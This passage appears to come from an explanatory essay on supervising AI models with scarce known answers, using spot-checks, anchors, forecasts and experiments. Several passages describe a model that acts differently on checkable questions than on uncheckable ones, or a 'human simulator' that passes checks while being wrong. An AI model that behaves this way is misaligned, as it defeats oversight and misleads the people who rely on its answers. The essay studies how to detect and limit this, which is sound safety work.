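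Their remedy is to check a random share p of the grades against those of a trusted teaching assistant. A student whose grade is checked earns more for matching the assistant, and all other grades earn a fixed reward. Honest grading pays if

p × (reward for a checked honest grade − reward for a checked lazy grade) ≥ cost of reading

Suppose reading takes effort worth 1 point, and a checked grade earns 8 points on average if it is honest and 3 if it is lazy. The assistant then has to check at least 1/5 of the grades.

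Continuing to reward agreement on the unchecked grades means the assistant has to check more grades. Suppose students who grade by length always agree and earn 5 points for it, while one who reads the essay agrees with them half the time and earns 2.5. The assistant must now check 47% of the grades before that one student gains by reading. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, a fixed reward needs no more checks than any of the agreement schemes they knew of. They also report that a system with fixed rewards worked well over three years in a large class.

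A simple rule may be easier for a model to learn than the truth, even though a model has no reading to avoid. That would suggest rewarding only the anchored answers in training and ignoring agreement on the rest. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that methods improved without the voted answers. But CARE and TraPO did better still by keeping some of the votes, so agreement can be useful if anchors are used to decide where to trust it.

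### Questions that nobody can check

The 1% error limit from 300 correct answers applies only to the questions from which the supervisor drew the sample. Errors within that limit could also be concentrated in one topic. If a topic makes up 0.5% of the questions, there is a 22% chance that the sample contains no questions on it, in which case the model could be wrong about the entire topic.

Questions that nobody can settle never enter the sample. Suppose a supervisor can find the correct answers to 80% of the questions, and all 300 checks come from these. Up to 1% of the AI's answers to these questions could still be wrong, as could all of its answers to the other 20%, so the overall error rate could be as high as 20.8%. More checks would reduce only the 0.8 percentage points that come from the checkable questions.

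A model may also behave differently on questions with known answers than on questions without them. The human simulator described earlier would pass any number of checks on questions that people can answer. Gao and colleagues assume that students grade every essay in the same way, which is reasonable because the assistant could check any of them. But a model can often use the wording to distinguish a question with a known answer, such as a school mathematics problem, from one without, such as a ten-year forecast.

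Training on labelled easy questions might help a model answer harder ones. Shafayat and colleagues cite work in which a scoring model trained only on the three easiest levels of the MATH collection helped other models learn to solve the two hardest, but they consider it unclear how far this extends. Success may also depend on the model, as it did when the probe was trained on comparisons of numbers and then had to recognise malicious computer commands.

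Labels in one subject can also fail to improve accuracy in others. Yang and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 questions from other subjects, rewarding it for confidence in its own answers. When they replaced this reward on the mathematics problems with one for correct answers, accuracy on tests in other subjects fell from 53.4% to 51.9%. Their own method of selecting unlabelled questions raised it to 56.9%.

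### Waiting for outcomes and running experiments

Some questions that nobody can answer today will have known answers later. A forecast about next month can serve as an anchor once that month has passed. Such anchors have an advantage over questions that people can already answer, because events sometimes contradict what people believe, and the supervisor would then find out that a human simulator was wrong. In the vault example, someone could eventually open the vault and see whether the diamond was there.

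However, outcomes contain less information than you would expect from their number. Forecasts that all depend partly on the pace of battery research, for example, are not independent checks. If the average correlation between their errors is only 0.05, 300 of them are worth about 19 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for panels of judges. A single outcome also rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If events that a model rates at 50% happen 55% of the time, it takes about 400 independent outcomes for the gap to reach twice its standard error. And a model that forecasts next month well may still forecast the next decade badly.

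A supervisor who runs experiments doesn't have to wait for events to happen and can choose which question to settle. The most useful experiments are those for which the remaining solutions predict different results. If each experiment has two possible results and excludes half of the remaining solutions, 20 experiments are enough to reduce a million solutions to one.

The choice of known answers matters even when there are infinitely many solutions. The parabola constraint allowed a network to report a pillow's position along a tilted ruler. Two measured heights can rule out every such reading if the pillow was at a different horizontal position for each. If the horizontal position was the same, the tilt can remain even after a thousand more measurements there.
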